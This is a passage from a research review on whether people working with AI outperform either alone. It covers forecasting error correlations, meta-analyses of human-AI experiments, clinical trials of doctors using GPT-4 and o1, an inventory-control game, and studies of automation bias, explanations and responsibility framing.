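Here *c* is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, *d* is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in her forecasts that is noise. If *d* and *n* are both 0.5, *c* must be below 0.25. A better forecaster has a smaller *n*, so she can tolerate less shared error. The people who can safely rely on the AI are therefore mostly those with poor judgement, which Byun and Wilder describe as a step towards automation.

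One study compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on questions from forecasting platforms and statistical series, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social-science experiments. Telling the model to argue against the obvious view reduced these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. No other instruction made either correlation negative. With this instruction, a cautious combination of human and AI forecasts on the social-science task had about 6% less error than the best human-only forecast.

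The 0.96 figure probably exaggerates how much the people and the models had in common, because an event that nobody could have foreseen produces a similar error in every forecast, whatever information the forecast used. The raw human forecasts were also poor. Their average squared error was 0.514, whereas answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. A simple statistical adjustment reduced the human error to 0.154, so much of the shared error may have been easy to remove.

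### How a less accurate partner can help

If errors matter as much as accuracy, a weaker partner may be worth having. Suppose someone's estimates of a distance have a standard deviation of 3 metres, and she can get one more opinion. If the two opinions have standard deviations *s* and *t* and their errors have a correlation *r*, the best weighted average has a variance of

*s*²*t*²(1 − *r*²) / (*s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*).

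A second person who is just as good, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 with hers, reduces the standard deviation to 2.77 metres. A machine with a standard deviation of 3.5 metres is less accurate than the second person, but if its errors have a correlation of only 0.4 with hers, it reduces the standard deviation to 2.68 metres and is the better partner. If the machine's own standard deviation were 4 metres, it would get her only to 2.80 metres, and the second person would be more useful.

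Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) estimated similar correlations from an image-recognition experiment in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They added varying amounts of noise to 1,200 pictures of things such as bears, boats and ovens, and had 145 people and five neural networks sort them into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Some noisy pictures were hard for nearly all the people but few of the networks, and for others the reverse was true.

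Steyvers and colleagues then combined pairs of answers statistically. Pairing a person with a less accurate network could work better than pairing two people. Pairing a network with a person could also work better than pairing it with another network, even when both networks were more accurate than the person. Mixed pairs had this advantage only when the person and the network were fairly similar in accuracy. AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes added less than a second person would have. The study compared mixed pairs with two people or two networks, whereas the usual test for complementarity compares them with one person or one network working alone.

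In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a task that is harder for people. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models had to pick the real version of a research abstract over one with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a human answer improved every team of one, two or three models.

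People and models were both right more often when they were more confident, and a statistical formula gave confident answers more weight. When Yáñez and colleagues left confidence out of the formula, adding a person no longer helped every team. But leaving it out did no harm in a noisy image task, because the networks were highly confident about almost everything and their confidence carried little information.

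In both image and abstract tasks, the formula learned how much weight to give each source from cases with known answers, the kind of joint record that Peng and colleagues find necessary. No person saw the AI's answer and decided how to use it. The experiments show that human answers contain information the models lack, but a person reading a model's answer may not weigh it as well as a formula would.

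Yáñez and colleagues also chose test items on which the models' lead over the experts was small, because they expected a large gap to prevent any gain from combining the two. The Llama 2 models they used were not the best available even at the time. As models improve, the experts will have fewer errors to correct, and they could not improve the answers of a model that never made a mistake.

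## What experiments on people working with AI have found

Two large syntheses combine hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that classifies or predicts. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covers generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first synthesis. Both found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation) but did not beat whichever of the two did best alone (complementarity).

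### What the averages mean

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and the quality of a text. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into an effect size, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the individual scores. If people alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.64 means people with AI average 76.4. The average person with AI would then do better than about 74% of the people without it.

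| | 2024 synthesis | 2026 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Number of comparisons | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Number of comparisons | 370 | 171 |

The 95% confidence intervals in brackets are narrow enough to make both averages fairly secure for the experiments covered, but g can mislead as a measure of practical benefit. A 5-point gain gives a g of 1.0 if the standard deviation of people's scores is 5, but only 0.25 if it is 20.

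In the 2024 data, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI, people with AI did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI alone outperformed people, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI but 0.74 above people alone. The sum of these last two differences suggests that the AI led people alone by about 1.3 standard deviations in such experiments, and that people using it closed a little under 60% of the gap.

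One research team tested people on two tasks, keeping the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI improved people's accuracy more on the hotel reviews (14 points against 9), but people using it were more accurate than the AI alone only on the bird photographs.

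Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but part of the contrast comes from how the results are scored, since a person who is better than the AI only has to beat her own score with the AI's help.

The results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose between fixed options with AI, they did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.27). For tasks such as writing a text or making an image, the average effect was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 comparisons and the true effect could easily be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think people and AI combine well on creative work because the person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the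 person then chose between their two answers.

### How much the experiments differ

Results varied greatly between experiments in both syntheses. In comparisons of people working with AI against the better of the person or the AI alone, chance differences in who took part explain only about 2% of the variation in results in the 2024 data and 6% in the 2026 data. The rest reflects real differences in the people, the tasks, the AI and the way the researchers combined them.

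The results vary widely, which those percentages don't show. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the 2024 data, estimates that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1. If they are normally distributed around the average of −0.23, roughly four in ten are positive. A hospital or company considering a particular tool therefore learns little from the average and would do better to test it with its own staff and cases.

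Neither synthesis includes tasks that a person can't do at all without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that many of the experiments in the 2024 synthesis measured only overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether people prevented a few very serious errors, as they might in bail decisions or radiology.

### An automated review of generative AI

AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 update. They followed citations to gather 15,495 records, of which 2,403 looked suitable from the title and abstract. After reading the full texts, they included 420 papers and extracted the averages, spreads and numbers of participants. The system repeats the search on a schedule, so the estimates will change as new studies appear.

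An automated review can miss studies or misread them, and an early mistake affects every later stage. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different company check another 30. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers. The disagreements about full papers came from papers it couldn't open. It found no wrong average, spread or sample size in the 30 papers it checked, but with a sample that small, up to one paper in ten could still contain a mistake. Two models may also misread a paper in the same way.

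The shortage of suitable experiments is a bigger problem than the automation. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update also tested the AI alone, so the −0.35 is based only on those. Eight of the 54 had unusual results, and without them the figure shrinks to −0.20. In the comparison with people alone, smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so the evidence lags behind the AI that people use now.

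In the update, results were better for both augmentation and complementarity when people and AI divided the labour, for example by handling different parts of a task. The 2024 synthesis had little evidence on this, because only three of its experiments had assigned separate parts in advance.

The evidence for dividing labour is still weak, especially for complementarity. If dividing labour made no difference, a result as large as the one Vaccaro and colleagues found would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.031), and they tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests. Tasks that divide neatly may also suit AI better for other reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend controlled experiments in which the same task is sometimes divided and sometimes not.

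### Whether people learn if they were right

Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 average underestimates what people can achieve with AI, because most of the experiments gave them no chance to learn. They coded the design of all 74 papers in that synthesis. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback during the main task on whether people's decisions were right.

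Feedback should matter most when the AI gives explanations for its answers. For example, someone sorting photographs of leaves by species might be told that the AI relied on the shape of the leaf's edge. If she also sees the right answer for each photograph, she can learn that this explanation often accompanies mistakes when the leaf is torn. Otherwise, she can judge the explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

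Berger and colleagues' estimates fit this account. The table shows how people with AI compared with the better of the two alone:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI gave explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

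Of these six results, only the loss when people got explanations but no feedback is clearly different from zero. The gain when people got both is based on 24 comparisons from at most five papers. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as a task that was easier to learn. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative, but they have shown that the experiments behind the pessimistic average mostly tested beginners who got no feedback.

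The three analyses seem to disagree about whether explanations help. The 2024 synthesis found no significant effect, Berger and colleagues found that explanations were associated with worse results unless people also got feedback, and the 2026 update found that they were associated with better results. But the update's finding concerns only augmentation, which explanations can improve without producing complementarity.

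Persuasive explanations could lead people to follow a strong AI more often, which would raise their scores without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The 2026 update doesn't report whether participants got feedback, so it can't confirm or refute Berger and colleagues' explanation.

Many jobs give little feedback. A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that the diagnosis was wrong. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or late feedback also obstructs learning, so experiments that reveal the right answer after every case may show how well people could perform with better feedback than they usually get.

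### Doctors with GPT-4

Medicine has some of the most detailed trials of people working with language models. The best known is reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). It took place in late 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested GPT-4. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from actual patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4.

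For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to then scored the whole answer. The percentages therefore measure the quality of the reasoning, not the share of correct diagnoses.

Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access would have done much better by copying its answers. The estimated benefit of access was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

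The 92% comes from only three attempts at each of six cases, and its lead over the doctors without AI could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The "AI alone" result also depended on people who had practised using GPT-4, because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave it. The doctors had to write their own, and only eight of the 50 used such models every week. They may have gained so little from GPT-4 because their instructions were poor or because they were reluctant to give up a first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

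A second trial by much the same team, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), covered decisions about what to do for a patient, which often have no single right answer. For example, a two-centimetre lump in the upper part of a patient's lung may well be cancer. An immediate biopsy may be best if the patient is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may be better if the patient has a short life expectancy.

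In this experiment, GPT-4 did help. Among 92 doctors, those with access to it scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 points after adjustment. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. The scoring list was meant to contain every reasonable point anyone might make, so a score of 43% isn't a failing mark.

That way of scoring may have favoured the AI group. Doctors earned credit for each good point and lost nothing for bad ones, so a longer answer could score higher without being better, and language models tend to write long answers. The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes more on each case. Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting the model made the doctors pause and consider the patient's circumstances. That would be a real benefit, but the trial can't separate it from the effect of writing more.

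The two trials differed in their cases and scoring as well as their tasks, so their results don't establish that AI helps doctors more with treatment plans than with diagnoses. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, warns against treating this contrast as a general rule.

GPT-4 and the doctors who used it scored nearly the same, but a newer model has since scored much higher. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same five management cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 41% for doctors using GPT-4. Different doctors graded these answers, and the scoring still rewarded thoroughness, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated. Even so, a jump this large shows how quickly a result about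 AI alone can go out of date. Brodeur and colleagues didn't test doctors using o1-preview, so their study doesn't show how much of the improvement doctors would have passed on to their patients.

### A system designed for joint diagnosis

If doctors got little from GPT-4 because they used it badly, a better design might help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this idea in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 doctors between December 2024 and January 2025, using the six cases and the scoring from the first diagnosis trial. They kept GPT-4 but gave it detailed standing instructions. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then produced a table showing which diagnoses both had suggested and which only one had, with a short criticism of each. The doctor could discuss the table with the AI before giving a final answer.

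Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first. Others wrote down their own answers and pasted them into the system before seeing its analysis.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, 92 doctors (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Joint diagnosis, 70 doctors (means) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |

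Doctors in both arrangements clearly scored higher than the 75% that doctors scored without AI, mainly because they gave fewer very poor answers. Neither arrangement beat the AI alone, which averaged 87% (Everett and colleagues also report a median of about 90%). The difference between the AI alone and the doctors using it wasn't statistically significant, but the AI's average is based on only 30 answers, too few to show that the two were equally good.

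The design may explain the improvement on the first trial, because the cases were the same and both GPT-4 alone and the doctors without AI scored about as well as before. Everett and colleagues reach the same conclusion. But they didn't include a group with the ordinary version of GPT-4, and doctors had become more familiar with chatbots in the year between the trials. The 75% also came from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's opinion, so those doctors had a second look at each case as well as advice. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to the ordinary or the customised version would show how much the design contributed.

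Doctors sometimes did worse after seeing the AI's analysis. Among those who answered before seeing it, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Most of the falls were by a single point. An average gain can hide such cases, and a hospital would want to know whether any of them involved a dangerous mistake.

Seeing the doctor's diagnoses first unexpectedly influenced the AI's own, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to ignore them while forming its answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it had gone first. Agreement from an AI that has seen the doctor's answer is therefore weak evidence that the doctor is right. A simple remedy would be for the software to collect the AI's answer before giving it the doctor's.

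### When doctors inform the model

AI can also diagnose better when it takes account of doctors' views. *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance* (Lam and colleagues, 2025) used 35 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. Trainee doctors first listed possible diagnoses on their own and then saw a list from o1, the best of five models tested. After seeing it, they were more accurate and tended to lengthen their lists slightly.

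The researchers then did the reverse and gave the doctors' lists to the models. The models put the right diagnosis first more often when they received the pooled lists of several doctors. A single doctor's list sometimes helped a model and sometimes made it less accurate. This may be because doctors overlook different diseases, so a group is more likely to include someone who thought of the right one, while one doctor's mistake can mislead the model.

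With only 35 cases and no senior doctors, the study can't show how large these benefits would be in a hospital. It does suggest a use for human judgement that most experiments leave out, which is to supply information to an AI that gives the final answer. In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 synthesis, the AI advised and the person decided. Collecting several doctors' opinions on every patient would be expensive, so the method would suit rare and puzzling illnesses better than routine ones.

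Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider evidence on doctors and language models in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, but found little to settle these questions. They searched for studies up to June 2025, and ten met their criteria. Combining two of them gave an average gain of 4.9 points in reasoning scores, but the result in a new setting could plausibly range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Where studies also tested the AI alone, doctors with AI didn't always beat it. Language models improved the quality of medical notes, but about 26 to 36% of the notes or statements examined contained factual errors, so someone still had to check them.

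### Written cases and actual patients

Almost all of these results come from written cases, in which someone has already interviewed the patient, examined him, ordered tests and decided which findings to write down. In a clinic, the doctor has to do all this herself, and a question she forgets to ask can matter more than how well she reasons about the answers. Language models also learn from text that includes cases in the same format, which may give them an advantage they would lose with a patient.

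Written cases also remove one of the main sources of complementarity, because the doctor and the AI have the same information about the patient. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that a patient is frightened, or know that he tends to play down his symptoms. An experiment with written cases could therefore miss complementarity that would appear in a clinic. But doctors in a clinic face interruptions and time pressure, which might make them use the AI less carefully. Testing this requires trials with actual patients, and some exist for narrower tools, such as those used in mammography screening.

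Brodeur and colleagues came closer to real care by using the records of 76 patients from an emergency department in Boston. Two senior doctors and OpenAI's o1 each gave a diagnosis at three stages, using only the text available at that point. Two other doctors then graded the answers and could rarely tell which ones came from the AI. The table shows how often each gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

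| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to hospital | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The AI's lead was largest at arrival, when the record contained the least information. The records were unedited, so the result is harder to attribute to someone having tidied up the cases. However, two doctors are a small sample, and the graders gave an answer the same score only 54% of the time.

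The study also compared the AI with doctors who only read the patients' records, while the doctors who treated these patients could see and question them. Emergency department staff mainly have to decide who can't wait, who needs a bed and what to do right away, rather than name the disease. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told NPR that the AI probably wouldn't have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*.

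No doctor in the emergency-room study used the AI, so the study measures what AI can do alone and doesn't show whether a doctor would do better with it. Brodeur and colleagues describe their comparison as a proof of concept and call for trials in actual care.

### Running a stockroom

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did find complementarity, in an experiment where 69 people in a classroom played a game about managing the supply of one product. In each round, players saw their stock, the orders on their way and recent sales, then decided how much to order. They earned a profit on each item sold and paid to store whatever was left, so ordering too little or too much reduced their earnings.

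A standard formula recommended an order in each round. It estimated demand from past sales and aimed for a target level of stock, but it knew nothing about the product itself. A language model could read the product's description and the date, consider the formula's recommendation and propose a different order with its reasons. Each player tried three arrangements, with a different product each time:

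| Who decided | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, using the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, using the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, using the formula and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's advice every four rounds | 0.464 |

People who saw the language model's proposal and made the final decision scored about 10% higher on a scaled measure of profit than the better of the person with the formula and the language model with the formula. That meets Baek and colleagues' definition of complementarity, but their "person alone" already had a data tool, the formula. They chose this comparison because many companies now work this way. The experiment can't show how people would have done without any tool.

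Players improved on the language model in three main ways. They changed their orders after sudden jumps in demand. They ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way. The language model sometimes made the same mistake, and players then ordered more than it proposed.

The players and the model relied on the same kind of general knowledge about the product and the calendar, but they didn't always fail in the same rounds. Players could also see the stock and sales that followed each decision, so they got some of the feedback that Berger and colleagues consider important. Baek and colleagues didn't test whether this feedback explained the result.

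The results depended heavily on who made the final decision. When players could only send the language model written advice every four rounds, the results were no better than when the model worked alone. Players giving advice in advance can't respond to an order that goes missing two rounds later. Baek and colleagues caution that stronger models, or better ways of giving advice, could narrow or even reverse the difference.

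They also asked whether individual players had gained, because a group average can show complementarity when no individual does. Suppose an AI scores 50, half the players score 40 alone and the other half score 70, so the players average 55. If the weak players copy the AI and the strong ones ignore it, the average rises to 60, which is higher than both the AI's score and the players' average alone. Yet no player has beaten both the AI's score and the score she got alone.

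No one played the same game both with and without the language model, so Baek and colleagues couldn't observe individual gains directly. They proved a minimum instead. For any score *t*, let *F*(*t*) be the share of people for whom the better of their own score and the AI's is at most *t*, and let *G*(*t*) be the share who score at most *t* when working with the AI. Then

share of people who gain ≥ the largest value of *F*(*t*) − *G*(*t*).

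If 70% of people could score at most 0.5 by the better of the two routes, but only 30% score that low with the AI, at least 40% must have gained from the combination. The method gave minimums of 60%, 30% and 36% for the three games.

The first figure is the most convincing. Only about 20 people played each game under each arrangement, and because the estimate can never be negative, chance can easily produce a value of 10 or 20%. The average individual gain was clearly positive only in the first game and was slightly negative in the second.

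The players' advantage may also be temporary. Baek and colleagues built their automated systems on small, fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger model might detect missing orders by itself, and the company could give any model a list of overdue deliveries.

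## How people misjudge machine advice and lose skill

People who get advice from a machine can go wrong by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Automation bias means following the machine when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than people.

### Why one person makes both errors

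Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 30 cases. The AI is right in 20 of them and she is right in 10, but she can't tell which are which, so she follows the AI 70% of the time. She then accepts 7 wrong answers and rejects 6 right ones, for 13 mistakes. If she trusts the AI more and follows it 90% of the time, she accepts 9 wrong answers and rejects 2 right ones. Her total falls to 11 mistakes, but more of them come from automation bias.

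A doctor who could partly tell good advice from bad would do much better. If she followed 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, she would make only 6 mistakes. A remedy that only raises or lowers her overall trust reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

For the same reason, agreement with an AI is hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists whose hospital had introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreements with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right or stopped questioning it.

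In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, Macnamara (2026) suggests that AI could cause more automation bias than older machines did, because it adapts to each input and often imitates an expert. It can also steer people's attention without their noticing. A researcher who asks an AI to highlight the key passages of an article may read the rest less carefully, even if she makes every judgement herself.

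### Radiologists who followed the AI without improving

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of how experts weigh AI advice. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Each read some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition, but had no access to the clinical history.

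No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, and an ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86%.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates were 18% closer to the AI's but no more accurate on average. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The radiologists could make use of new information, since the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

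Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. It is easiest to see in odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. In the model that fitted best,

final odds = (AI's odds / usual odds)^0.26 × (radiologist's own odds)^0.88.

The usual odds reflect how common the condition is. If the two sources were independent, an ideal user would give each an exponent of 1.

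For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and for one patient the radiologist's estimate is 20% and the AI's is 80%. The AI's estimate gives odds of 4, which is 36 times the average patient's odds of 1/9. The radiologist's estimate gives odds of 1/4. If the evidence is independent, the final odds should be 36 × 1/4 = 9, or a 90% chance. With the measured weights, the final odds are only about 0.75, or a 43% chance. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's estimate automation neglect.

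Underweighting can't explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. The harm came from treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, a form of correlation neglect. Suppose the radiologist has noticed a faint shadow and put the chance of disease at 10%. The AI detects the same shadow and predicts 30%. Because that is above the usual 10%, she counts it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate to about 17%. If the AI's prediction adds nothing she hasn't already considered, she should stay at 10%.

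The data support this explanation. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal user would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also identified the cases in which double counting should move estimates in the wrong direction. In those cases, the AI increased the radiologists' average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where their model predicted that the AI would help, the average error fell by 0.095.

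Kong and colleagues found much less double counting among online workers using chatbots, but those workers and the models had little information in common, unlike a radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray.

Open distrust doesn't seem to be the cause either. Only 16% of the radiologists who answered a closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate, and paying people for accuracy made no significant difference. Results also varied widely between radiologists, 48% of whom did improve with the AI. The AI was an academic model first published in 2019, and a newer one might contribute more that radiologists can't see for themselves. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same tendency to underweight advice in an experiment where the AI gave its recommendations in words rather than numbers.

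### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have found people both reluctant and eager to rely on algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice. People changed their answers more when they believed the advice came from an algorithm than from other people.

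The experiments tested different situations. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other people, and their participants hadn't seen it make mistakes. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its answer and their own. National security professionals also gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Appreciation therefore seems most likely when people know little about the subject and haven't seen the algorithm err, and aversion more likely when they have seen it err or consider themselves experts.

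A doctor may give an AI's advice more weight than she would give a colleague's, but still less than its accuracy justifies.

Macnamara attributes aversion partly to the fact that most algorithms, unlike people, can't explain their decisions or take responsibility for them and have no reputation to protect. Clear, objective criteria for judging the result reduce aversion. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a JAMA article by Emanuel and colleagues, aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. That figure doesn't measure how much accuracy people lost. Emanuel and colleagues use it to argue that AI alone may soon outperform supervised AI at several medical tasks. Two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, which is a reason to look for other evidence too.

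### Deciding first and showing uncertainty

Having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's can reduce automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with making people wait for the advice or ask for it. Participants chose healthy substitutes for ingredients in meals. These measures made them less likely to follow wrong advice than a simple explanation did, but they disliked the designs that worked best.

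Committing to an answer can also make people reject good advice. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists gave their own answer first and usually kept it even when they were wrong and the AI was right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's analysis first, but the gap was too small to settle which order is better. Deciding first makes most sense where the AI is often wrong or where its mistakes do serious harm. It also preserves an independent opinion, which a hospital can later compare with the AI's.

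Showing the AI's uncertainty is not always enough to prevent people from misjudging its advice. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw a probability for each condition but still did worse when the AI was unsure. A prediction of 30% may sound cautious, but it is evidence for a disease that only 10% of patients have, and a radiologist can't tell from the number alone how much of that evidence she has already used. The experiment didn't test whether a plain yes or no would have been better. A more useful display might point out what the AI has found that the radiologist has missed.

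### Explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of an explanation matters. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case. Some worked without AI. Others saw one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

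| Advice | AI's top diagnosis right | Gain over no AI | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

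The list of five diagnoses encouraged automation bias the most. Doctors often use such lists to keep an open mind, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other options. A radiologist who would otherwise have thought of a sixth disease may settle for the best of the five.

Radiologists did best when they saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues think it helped them spot the AI's errors. Their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often (30%) as those who saw little explanation (25 to 31%). They did better partly because they followed correct advice slightly more often, and partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when asked to reason step by step.

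Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove that advantage. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right, step-by-step reasoning still performed better. When they kept only the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, but this excluded the cases where the format might have mattered most. The AI alone also outperformed every group of radiologists.

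Longer explanations also have drawbacks. The reasoning averaged 189 words per case, compared with 63 for the shortest format. Macnamara cites research in which more detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely too much on the system, while sparser ones led them to question it. A hospital choosing a format should therefore measure how often people follow the AI's wrong answers, as well as their overall accuracy.

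### Assigning responsibility

Another possible remedy is to tell people that they are responsible. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this on 96 doctors in China, in four groups of 24. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then change the diagnosis if the advice differed.

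| What doctors heard about responsibility | Final diagnosis right | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing specific | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| The doctor and the AI share it equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| A reminder whenever the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling doctors that they bore full responsibility made no measurable difference. Macnamara even cites a study in which people who felt more responsible for the outcome relied more on an algorithm. Doctors told they shared responsibility with the AI became badly overconfident or underconfident. They may also have been less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance.

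The reminders look promising because they raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, or about 30 more correct diagnoses among the group's 240. However, the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the reminders as also prompting doctors to verify and reconsider, so a prompt to "check again" that didn't mention responsibility might have worked just as well.

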